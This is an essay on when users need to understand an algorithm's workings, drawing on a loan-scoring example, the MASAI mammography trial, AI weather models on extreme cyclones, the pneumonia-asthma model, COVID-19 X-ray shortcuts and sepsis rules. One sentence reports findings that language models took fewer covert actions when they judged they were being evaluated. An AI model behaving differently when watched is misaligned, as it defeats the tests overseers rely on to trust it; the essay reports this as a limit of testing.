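In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon puts a device in Mr. Truetemp's head without telling him. A temperature sensor on his scalp sends accurate readings to a chip in his brain, which turns them into thoughts. Truetemp suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking a thermometer. He is right, but he doesn't know that the thought depends on the sensor. If a woollen hat warmed the sensor, he would start to get the temperature wrong and have no idea why.

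In 1986, Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that his inexplicable beliefs kept turning out to be true. He hasn't noticed this, so he probably isn't clairvoyant. Beddor extends this argument to Truetemp, who has every reason to think that he is an ordinary person and that ordinary people can't feel the temperature to a tenth of a degree. On this view, a reliable process justifies a belief unless the believer has evidence that undermines it.

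Beddor tests Goldman's reply with the case of Baby Norman, who is also clairvoyant and comes to believe that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young to have noticed that he lacks evidence of special powers, so Goldman's argument doesn't apply to him. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, and he suggests that anyone who sees an important difference between the baby and the adult has some reason to accept Goldman's reply. But he also points out that reliabilists wanted to explain justification without relying on notions such as evidence, and that they must now explain what it means for evidence to undermine a belief.

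I think these cases show less about transparency than they seem to, because Norman and Truetemp don't know what their beliefs depend on and also have no evidence that those beliefs are usually true. Suppose Norman wrote down his hunches for ten years, checked each one in the newspaper and found that all of them were right. He would still have no idea how they arise or what might interfere with them, but it would be much harder to call his belief about the president irrational.

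The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example, also from Goldman. Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. He may be unable to describe her technique in detail, but he can still conclude that it is fairly reliable. A loan officer whose bank has tested an opaque program is more like Henry than like BonJour's Norman.

### When to overrule the program

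Henry can't tell when Geraldine will miss. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 85 per cent of applicants correctly, whether or not their incomes vary, and must either always follow the program or never follow it. She should follow it at a branch like those in the bank's test, where it is right 93.2 per cent of the time, and ignore it at the fishing-town branch, where it is right 74 per cent of the time. The two options are equally good when about 27 per cent of applicants have incomes that vary.

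But she can do better than either if she follows the program for applicants with steady incomes and uses her own judgement for the rest. Out of the original 1,000 people, the program judges 882 of the 900 with steady incomes correctly, and she judges 85 of the other 100 correctly. That makes 967 correct judgements, or 96.7 per cent. In the fishing town, the same policy gets 91.5 per cent right.

This only works if she can recognise unusual cases. If she knows that the program makes mistakes but not where, and overrules it for 100 people at random, about 90 of them will have steady incomes. The expected accuracy then falls to 92.4 per cent, slightly worse than if she had never interfered. Overruling the program improves accuracy only if more than about 27 per cent of the people for whom she does it have unusual incomes, so she can still help even if she misses some unusual cases and overrules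 the program for some people with steady incomes.

An officer who knows the program's rule has a good chance of spotting when it has misjudged an applicant. She sees from an applicant's file that he earned 70,000 three years ago, 20,000 the year after and 60,000 last year, and she knows that the program used only the last figure. Another officer may notice the same swings and have all the facts he needs about the applicant, but because he doesn't know how the program used them, he may assume that it has already allowed for the swings.

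### Could testing do the same job?

The bank could give the second officer the same advantage without explaining the program. It could test the program separately on different groups, find that it is right about only half of the people with variable incomes, and tell its officers to judge those people themselves. The second officer would then reach 96.7 per cent without knowing why the instruction works.

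Or the program could attach a confidence score to each recommendation. Such scores are calibrated if they match the success rate; for example, recommendations with a confidence of 98 per cent are right 98 per cent of the time. If applicants with steady incomes got a confidence of 98 per cent and the others got 50, the officer could overrule the program whenever its confidence was below her own 85 per cent, and she would again reach 96.7 per cent.

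This is a serious objection to the claim that users need transparency, and I think it succeeds where the bank knows the relevant groups and has enough data on them. A tested instruction is also easier to follow than an explanation, and an officer who reasons from what she knows about the rule may overestimate how much a varying income matters.

Even calibrated scores can miss important differences between applicants. This program receives only last year's income and the applicant's debt, so it has to give the same confidence to two people with the same figures, even if only one has a steady income. A program that reported 93.2 per cent confidence for everyone in the test would be perfectly calibrated over those 1,000 people, but it wouldn't help the officer tell which applicants to worry about. To distinguish applicants with steady incomes from those without, the bank would have to give the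 program earlier years' incomes too, and someone would first have to realise that they matter.

Somebody also has to establish whether a confidence score is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks at it, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that it is reliable. She has learned nothing about the gauge, because she never checked the tank in any other way. Similarly, the bank has to compare its confidence scores with what borrowers actually did, and the comparison is evidence about the kind of borrowers it included.

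Separate tests of different groups don't share the first limitation, because testers can sort people by facts that the program never receives. But someone has to think of the groups. The 315 inputs of the Rotterdam fraud model make 49,455 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more, or facts outside the model. Many groups will also be too small to support firm conclusions. If the bank has only ten cases to test from some group, a program that is right half the time in that group still has about a one in 18 chance of getting eight or more of them right. Knowing what the program depends on helps testers decide which groups deserve a closer look.

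New conditions are a harder problem, because nobody has tested the program under them. Suppose shops begin to offer instalment plans that don't appear in credit files. An applicant has an income of 50 and a recorded debt of 16, in thousands, so his score is 100 − 48 = 52 and the program recommends approval. But he also owes 4 on instalment plans. If the program had counted his full debt of 20, his score would have been 40 and it would have recommended refusal. The bank has no past borrowers of this kind to test the program on, and it may take years to find out whether the new ones repay. The program's confidence scores can't reflect the change either, because the applicant's file looks the same as the file of someone who owes only 16.

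An officer who knows that the program counts only recorded debt can see the problem as soon as she hears about the plans. She can ask applicants about them and work out what the score would have been with the full debt. She may be wrong about how much the unrecorded debt matters, since people who pay by instalments might be unusually careful with money. But she has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, which the bank can test.

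Grote and colleagues report the view that transparency may be unnecessary for justified trust if developers test a model on data representative of the cases it will be used on and put the right outside safeguards in place. Durán's computational reliabilism takes roughly this position. The instalment plans show why the first condition is hard to meet, since no test the bank ran before the plans existed could have represented the applicants who use them.

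### Predicting an output and predicting an error

An officer who can predict every recommendation still can't tell from the rule alone which borrowers would repay. To predict an error, she has to compare f(x) with t(x), and she can't learn anything about t(x) without knowledge of borrowers.

She can't expect to do this for every applicant. The program has only two possible recommendations, so if she always knew what it would recommend and whether that would be right, she would already know the correct answer and wouldn't need the program. But she can realistically learn that errors are more common in certain kinds of case. The officer who worries about variable incomes knows both that the program uses only last year's income and that one year's income is a poor guide to what a fisherman can afford.

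Knowledge of fishing and knowledge of the program are each of little use without the other. Someone who understands fishing but not the program can't tell whether it allows for bad years. The programmer who wrote the rule may see nothing wrong with using one year's income if he doesn't know how fishing works. Testing the program separately on different groups can replace both kinds of knowledge, but only where the bank has results for people like the applicant.

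Sometimes the knowledge of the subject is so common that people hardly notice using it. If the model that sorts dogs from wolves relies on snow, for example, anyone can predict that it will label a dog in the snow a wolf, and everyone knows that this is an error. Grote and colleagues warn that outside such textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a particular statistical pattern makes a model more or less robust. They mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A doctor who knew exactly how a diagnostic program weighed those symptoms could have predicted its output for each new patient, but to realise that the outputs were becoming less trustworthy, she would also have had to know that the disease had changed.

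## What happens when a system is reliable but opaque?

An opaque program can serve its users well if the cases stay much the same and someone later finds out whether its outputs were right. Breast cancer screening comes close to meeting these conditions. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Researchers in Sweden therefore tested whether a commercial program could take over part of the work, although the radiologists had no rule for working out its scores.

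### Mammograms in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

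The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas in the image and scored each one. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which she was told to do only at the end of her own reading. The program also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

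A radiologist therefore knew roughly how much a score should worry her and where in the picture to look. But she couldn't tell how the score would have changed if a lump had been smaller or had a smoother edge. She also couldn't predict which examinations would get a 9 and which a 10, even though only a 10 meant that a colleague would look at the picture too. She couldn't check the source code either, because the company doesn't share it.

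Hernström and colleagues counted the cancers that each kind of screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

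| | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

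With the program, screening required 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as they had set out to do, but did not establish that the program reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with the program found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers turned up afterwards (about 82 with the program and 93 without it, based on the rates in the table). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years, and some might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and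 that screening with the program found no more of the low-grade early growths that doctors most worry about treating needlessly. This is reassuring, but it will take longer to learn how many women benefited.

Opacity did little harm here, partly because the radiologists used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women whom the program had flagged as extra-high risk. Biopsies showed whether a recalled woman had cancer, and later diagnoses revealed the cancers that screening had missed. The researchers also checked the results along the way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without it, enough to show that detection hadn't fallen.

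The trial tested the program and the radiologists together. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would look harder at high-risk pictures and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. The scores, the marks and the second readings may each have contributed to the result, and the trial can't separate their effects. A clinic that adopts the whole arrangement doesn't need to separate them, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug that did well in trials without knowing how it works.

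A clinic that changes part of the arrangement has less reason to rely on the trial's results. The trial used one make of X-ray machine in one Swedish region, where radiologists recall few women by international standards. Another clinic may face a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. This is why the loan program's accuracy of 93.2 per cent didn't carry over to the fishing town. Even in MASAI, the program's calibration implied that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2 per cent did.

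The program can change too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the shares were almost equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. The update looks like an improvement, but researchers had to run both versions to find that out, because a radiologist couldn't have inferred any of these numbers from her experience with the old one.

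Opacity also makes it hard for users to reason about a system's weak spots. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers with the program and 40 without it. These cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the program tends to give such cancers low scores, but an earlier study of past images doesn't support that. If the program used a rule they could follow, they might have been able to check whether it gives too little weight to the signs of lobular cancer, but as it is, they have to wait for more cases.

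Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that the fall in interval cancers was not significant but says the trial confirms that AI-supported reading has a place in future screening.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters check their programs far more often than radiologists check theirs, because every forecast comes true or fails within days. Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations of atmospheric physics. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six or twelve hours, then forecast further ahead by using each prediction to make the next. They have matched or beaten the best physics-based programs on many standard measures for forecasts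 up to about ten days ahead, and they run thousands of times faster.

These scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI model called FourCastNet handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values so that one unusual run would not mislead them.

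The versions did about equally well on global weather and on weak cyclones. The one trained without strong storms predicted cyclone paths about as well as the one trained on everything. The researchers then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the versions trained with strong storms predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them predicted that the storm would first weaken and then stay above 980 hectopascals for five days. Across all 20 cyclones, this version did worst when it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, because it forecast that the storm would weaken.

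A forecaster would have had no warning of this. The forecasts looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate cyclone, and the model's good record on other weather would have encouraged her to believe them. Checking whether the forecasts obeyed physics would not have told her which version of the model to trust. In a real cyclone, the winds and pressure differences balance each other in a known way. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down near the storm's centre in forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, but it broke down about as badly in forecasts from the version trained on everything, which predicted the storms' strength fairly well.

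Knowing what was in the training data would have helped the forecaster only a little. The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, so if she had assumed that the model needed only examples of low pressure, she would have wrongly expected it to cope with Hurricane Lee. Sun and colleagues think those storms didn't help because different physical processes drive them. They also trained a version after removing strong cyclones only from the western Pacific. On storms there, it did much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones, and on three of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on everything. A forecaster who thought the model learned each ocean separately would have expected it to fail on those storms.

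The researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, although they expect similar limits in other models that learn the same way. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a related weakness in Pangu-Weather. This AI model predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based programs overall but does poorly on the rare cyclones that turn suddenly.

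### Do the newest weather models have the same problem?

Two later studies of record-breaking weather reach opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with a single high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and found that the physics-based forecast did better on records. The sample contained 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, according to Physics World. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the AI models tend to stay within the extremes of their training data, while physics-based models have no such limit. His co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models remain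 indispensable for the most extreme events.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 degrees or a record 40, a model trained to minimize its average squared error will forecast 37, even if it has the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based program produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast the record. For a fairer comparison, they used AI models that produce dozens of different forecasts for the same day and compared them with a similar group of 50 physics-based forecasts.

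The researchers found that the AI models did better than the physics-based forecasts on heat records over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the better of the two AI models, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to a similar level, but those forecasts still scored worse on the researchers' main measures.

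The result depends on which temperature data the models are compared with. Thermometers don't cover every point on the map, so researchers use reconstructions that combine measurements with a physical model. Two standard reconstructions contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,000 are in both. The AI models were clearly ahead on one reconstruction, and the results were mixed on the other. The AI models were also ahead when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one kind of weather, and they say their results don't rule out limits on what AI models can extrapolate.

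Their findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who point out that an event without precedent in one region may have happened elsewhere. A temperature that breaks the record in London, for example, is not unusual in Madrid. An AI model can therefore forecast many local records from weather in its training data, but a cyclone stronger than any on record is a harder test.

A cyclone forecast can also be good in one respect and poor in another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 under its research name, FGN. FGN located about 90 per cent of the 41 comparable cyclones from 2025 more accurately than the European Centre's group of physics-based forecasts did. Yet it tended to underestimate the strongest winds for much of the forecast period, while the physics-based forecasts stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. Someone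 could use FGN's track to decide which towns to evacuate, but should be wary of using its wind speeds to judge whether roofs will hold. We know about this difference only because researchers scored location and strength separately.

Opacity does forecasters little harm in ordinary weather, since they would soon notice if the model got worse. But they can't build up a record of its accuracy on storms of a kind that has never happened, and they can check its forecast of such a storm only after the storm has struck.

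### Why did asthma lower the predicted risk of death?

Both of these programs answered the question their users were asking, though sometimes badly. A program can also be accurate about a slightly different question. In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, American researchers were training models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret.

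The researchers also tried a method that produced readable rules from the same data. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was medically wrong, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care because they considered them to be in danger. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data recorded their asthma and their survival, and the models learned to connect the two.

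Suppose that 11 of every 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 with asthma would die at home, but only 5 die because doctors send them to intensive care. A model trained on these patients will predict a 5 per cent risk of death for those with asthma and 11 per cent for the others. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, it would start with the patients with asthma, who most need to stay. If it sent 1,000 of them home, 200 would die instead of 50.

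Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this. Patients with asthma in the test would also have gone to intensive care, and about 5 per cent of them would have died, as the model predicted, so a larger test would only have increased confidence in that figure. A model that predicted 20 per cent would have given the doctors the answer they needed but done worse on the test.

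The test measured how well the model predicted deaths under the treatment that patients actually received. The hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they treated patients differently, but the data couldn't show how many asthma patients would die at home, because they had all been in intensive care. A doctor who knew that the model connected asthma with survival could have seen the danger at once, but one who saw only a low risk score from a neural network would have had no reason to suspect that asthma had lowered it.

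The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, although the networks ranked patients by risk more accurately than the simpler statistical method they preferred (an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77). They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other connections of this kind that no readable rule had happened to reveal.

That worry turned out to be reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it again gave people with asthma a lower risk. It did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received care sooner or more intensively.

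### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In the asthma case, the test patients were like the training patients, and the problems would have begun when hospitals changed their treatment. During the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported that models could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but such models performed worse as soon as researchers tried them on X-rays from elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models in the same way and examined what they relied on.

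Because the teams were short of X-rays from people with COVID-19, they often took these from one collection and X-rays of people without the disease from another. Any difference between the collections then helped to predict the diagnosis, including the letters radiographers put on the film to mark left and right, the edges of the image and the way patients held their shoulders. A feature like this is a shortcut because it was correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on whether someone is ill. Grote and colleagues also mention annotations in the margins of medical images as a typical shortcut.

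DeGrave and colleagues' models had an AUC close to 1, the score for a perfect ranking, on new pictures from the same collections. On pictures from other hospitals, it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers then used methods that highlight influential parts of a picture and others that alter a picture until the model's output changes. Both indicated that the models relied on lettering and borders as well as the lungs. A doctor who had only the first test result would have expected the model to rely on signs of disease, and couldn't have anticipated that a different style of lettering might change its output.

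Testing at other hospitals exposed much of the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may not expose all of it, because the same shortcut may work at several hospitals. For example, staff in many hospitals X-ray very ill patients in bed. A model that only recognised bedside X-rays could do fairly well in all of those hospitals and still miss a patient who walked in with early symptoms.

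Machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans had little lasting use in medicine. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed 62 studies of such models and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some teams had used X-rays of young children as examples of healthy lungs, so their models may simply have learned to tell adults from children.

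Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond rushed pandemic research. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained models to tell from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing gives 0.5. Knees don't show whether someone drinks beer or eats beans, so the models must have picked up other differences between the patients or the places that took the X-rays. The shortcut is easy to spot here because the question is absurd, but few readers would have been suspicious if the models had predicted a disease equally well.

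A test at another hospital also can't help if the system detects the test and changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models took fewer covert actions when they classified the situation as an evaluation.

### When later outcomes mislead

If a hospital had sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, checking outcomes would eventually have exposed the mistake, but only after more of them had died than the model predicted. Grote and colleagues use the term "performativity" for cases like this, in which using a model changes the conditions it makes predictions about.

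Acting on a wrong prediction can hide the mistake. A program might wrongly predict that a certain group of patients will die whatever doctors do. If the doctors believe it and stop giving them a treatment that would have saved many of them, the patients die and the hospital records the predictions as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at telling who will die after the hospital starts using it. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would have no reason to stop using it.

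Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect whether it rains, a mammography score can affect the patient's outcome, because a radiologist who trusts a low score may overlook a cancer and leave it to grow. The MASAI researchers could detect such harm because they used the program for only some of the women. They compared these women with 52,872 others whose radiologists saw no score, and counted the cancers diagnosed in both groups.

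## What happens when a system is transparent but unreliable?

Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. A nurse who knows about the error can still find the correct temperature by subtracting two degrees from every reading. If the display shows 39.4, she knows that the patient's temperature is 37.4 and that he has no fever.

Another thermometer is wrong by a random amount, anywhere from two degrees too low to two too high. Even if the nurse knows which loose wire causes the error, a reading of 39 could come from a patient at any temperature from 37 to 41. She knows how far off the reading could be but can't correct it. Averaging 25 readings would almost always bring her within half a degree if the errors were independent. That would work because she had collected more information, but it wouldn't help with the first thermometer, whose average would still be two degrees too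 high.

Some errors that aren't random are also impossible to correct. A third thermometer is accurate up to 39 degrees and shows 39 for anything hotter. The nurse can predict its reading at any temperature, but when she sees 39 she can't tell a temperature of 39.5 from one of 41. Someone who knows what a thermometer shows at each temperature can work out the true temperature from a reading only if no other temperature gives the same reading.

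Transparency lets people correct systematic errors they can identify, but it can't supply information that the system never collected or that it lost during processing.

### Four signs and a threshold

Real decision rules often have both kinds of fault. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 1991, a conference of specialists defined it as an infection plus at least two of the four signs used to diagnose systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS).

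Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia and failing kidneys. He takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart.

| Sign | Counts if | This patient | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Above 38°C or below 36°C | 37.4°C | No |
| Heart rate | Above 90 beats a minute | 84 | No |
| Breathing | Above 20 breaths a minute, or carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries below 32 mmHg | 24 breaths, normal carbon dioxide | Yes |
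| White blood cells | Above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature | 11,000, few immature | No |

He has one sign out of four, so by this definition he doesn't have sepsis, even though he has an infection and his kidneys are failing. His doctor can see at once that he would have qualified with a heart rate of 91 or a temperature of 38.1.

Patients like him were fairly common. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, examined records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. They found 109,663 patients with both an infection and organ failure, and 13,278 of them, about one in eight, had fewer than two of the signs. The death rate among these patients was 27.7 per cent in 2000 and still 9.3 per cent in 2013, although treatment had improved for everyone.

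The researchers also tested whether two signs mark the point where an infection becomes dangerous. Each extra sign raised the odds of death by about 13 per cent, and the second sign made no more difference than the others. If two signs were the threshold, the risk of death should have jumped between patients with one sign and patients with two.

The criteria also picked out many people who didn't have sepsis. A woman with a broken hip and no infection may have a heart rate of 108 and take 22 breaths a minute because she is in pain, which gives her two signs. Churpek, Zadravecz and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence and Prognostic Value of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome*, studied 269,951 patients on ordinary wards at five hospitals. On arrival at the ward, 14.5 per cent had two or more signs, and 47 per cent had them at least once during their stay. The researchers concluded that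 screening ward patients for sepsis this way would be impractical.

Their abstract doesn't report how many of these patients had infections, but smaller studies do report such figures. Comstedt, Storgaard and Lassen (2009), in *The Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) in acutely hospitalised medical patients*, could apply the criteria to 365 people newly admitted to hospital. Of the 154 who met them, 66 had an infection, as did 41 of the 211 who didn't. A doctor who looked for infection only in the first group would have examined 88 people without an infection and missed 38 per cent of the people with one. Douglas, Casamento and Jones (2016), in *Point prevalence of general ward patients fulfilling criteria for systemic inflammatory response*, found that 23 per cent of the patients on a hospital's wards on a single day met the criteria, and only a third of these had evidence of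 infection.

### Using a rule whose mistakes are predictable

A doctor who knows the criteria can foresee many of these mistakes. She can see that both of the woman's signs are ordinary effects of pain, treat the pain and measure the signs again. She also knows that the beta-blocker is holding down the man's heart rate, so she can treat him as though he had met the second criterion. This is like subtracting two degrees from the thermometer's reading, but less exact, because she doesn't know how fast his heart would beat without the drug.

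For some groups of patients, doctors need to correct the rule's results in both directions. *Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome in Patients Hospitalized for Acute Decompensation of Cirrhosis* (Borgonovo, Baldin and colleagues, 2021) points out that liver disease may make the criteria worse at predicting who will do badly. For instance, an enlarged spleen can lower the white-cell count without any infection, while beta-blockers, which many of these patients take, can hide a fast heartbeat. A liver specialist who knows the rule will expect both errors.

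A doctor who knows the rule well still lacks the information it leaves out. A patient with sepsis and a patient with an inflamed pancreas may have the same temperature, heart rate, breathing and white-cell count, in which case the criteria can't tell them apart. The thresholds also discard information, since a heart rate of 91 counts as much as one of 150. Knowing the rule helps the doctor only by letting her see which facts are missing, and she has to order other tests to find out whether a patient has an infection and whether his organs are failing.

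She also needs time to make these corrections. When nearly half the patients on a ward meet the criteria at some point, even a false alarm with an obvious explanation takes someone away from other work. The studies above recorded how often patients met the criteria and what happened to them. They didn't measure how well doctors allowed for the rule's mistakes, so we can't tell from them how much harm its transparency prevented.

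### Why specialists dropped the rule

Doctors could have noticed the excess of false alarms long before 2015. *The Natural History of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS)*, an early study of three intensive care units and three general wards, had already found that 68 per cent of 3,708 patients met the criteria. Specialists who revised the definition in 2001 recognised its limitations but thought they had too little evidence to replace it.

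In 2016, another group did replace the old definition. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 19 members of the group considered the use of two or more SIRS criteria unhelpful. These signs show that the body is reacting to something, often in a healthy way. In reply to a reader, Singer explained that the old definition classed everyone with a suspected infection and two signs as "septic", however sick they were.

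The new definition requires organ dysfunction. Doctors measure this with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that grades how badly each of several organ systems is working. A patient has sepsis if an infection has raised the score by two points or more. The man with pneumonia could now qualify because of his kidneys, but the woman with the broken hip would not, since she has no infection.

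SOFA is also a points score that a doctor can work out from a published table. The specialists replaced a transparent rule that used the wrong information with another transparent rule that used better information. The first rule's transparency made this easier, because the threshold of two signs was public and Kaukonen and colleagues could test whether that number made sense.

The old rule is still used in some places. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that the measure behind American hospitals' quality reports on sepsis uses two or more SIRS criteria, now together with organ dysfunction.

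### The Epic Sepsis Model

A doctor is worse off with an unreliable system she can't follow than with one she can. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released a program that calculated a sepsis score for every patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that they measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight people to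 find one case.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that each hospital should set its own. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients. The AUC takes every possible threshold into account, so the choice of threshold can't explain why it was only 0.63. Epic's stronger point was that the program would probably have picked up 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

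Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the poor result to how Epic built the model. Epic identified past cases of sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Epic had also used antibiotics as an input to the model. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, and the score then rises partly because of the prescription. A colleague who sees only the higher score may take it as independent support for her suspicion. If he knew that the score depended on the prescription, he could discount the rise. With the SIRS criteria, he would at least know that her suspicion had not raised the patient's temperature.

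Whether Epic's model counts as opaque depends on the user. Mathematically it was quite simple, a kind of weighted sum (a penalised logistic regression). Epic told Healthcare IT News that its customers had "complete transparency", while the Michigan researchers objected that the model was proprietary. Both could be right, since an analyst at a hospital that has bought the software may be able to study the inputs, while a nurse on the ward sees only a number and an outside researcher may see neither the inputs nor the number.

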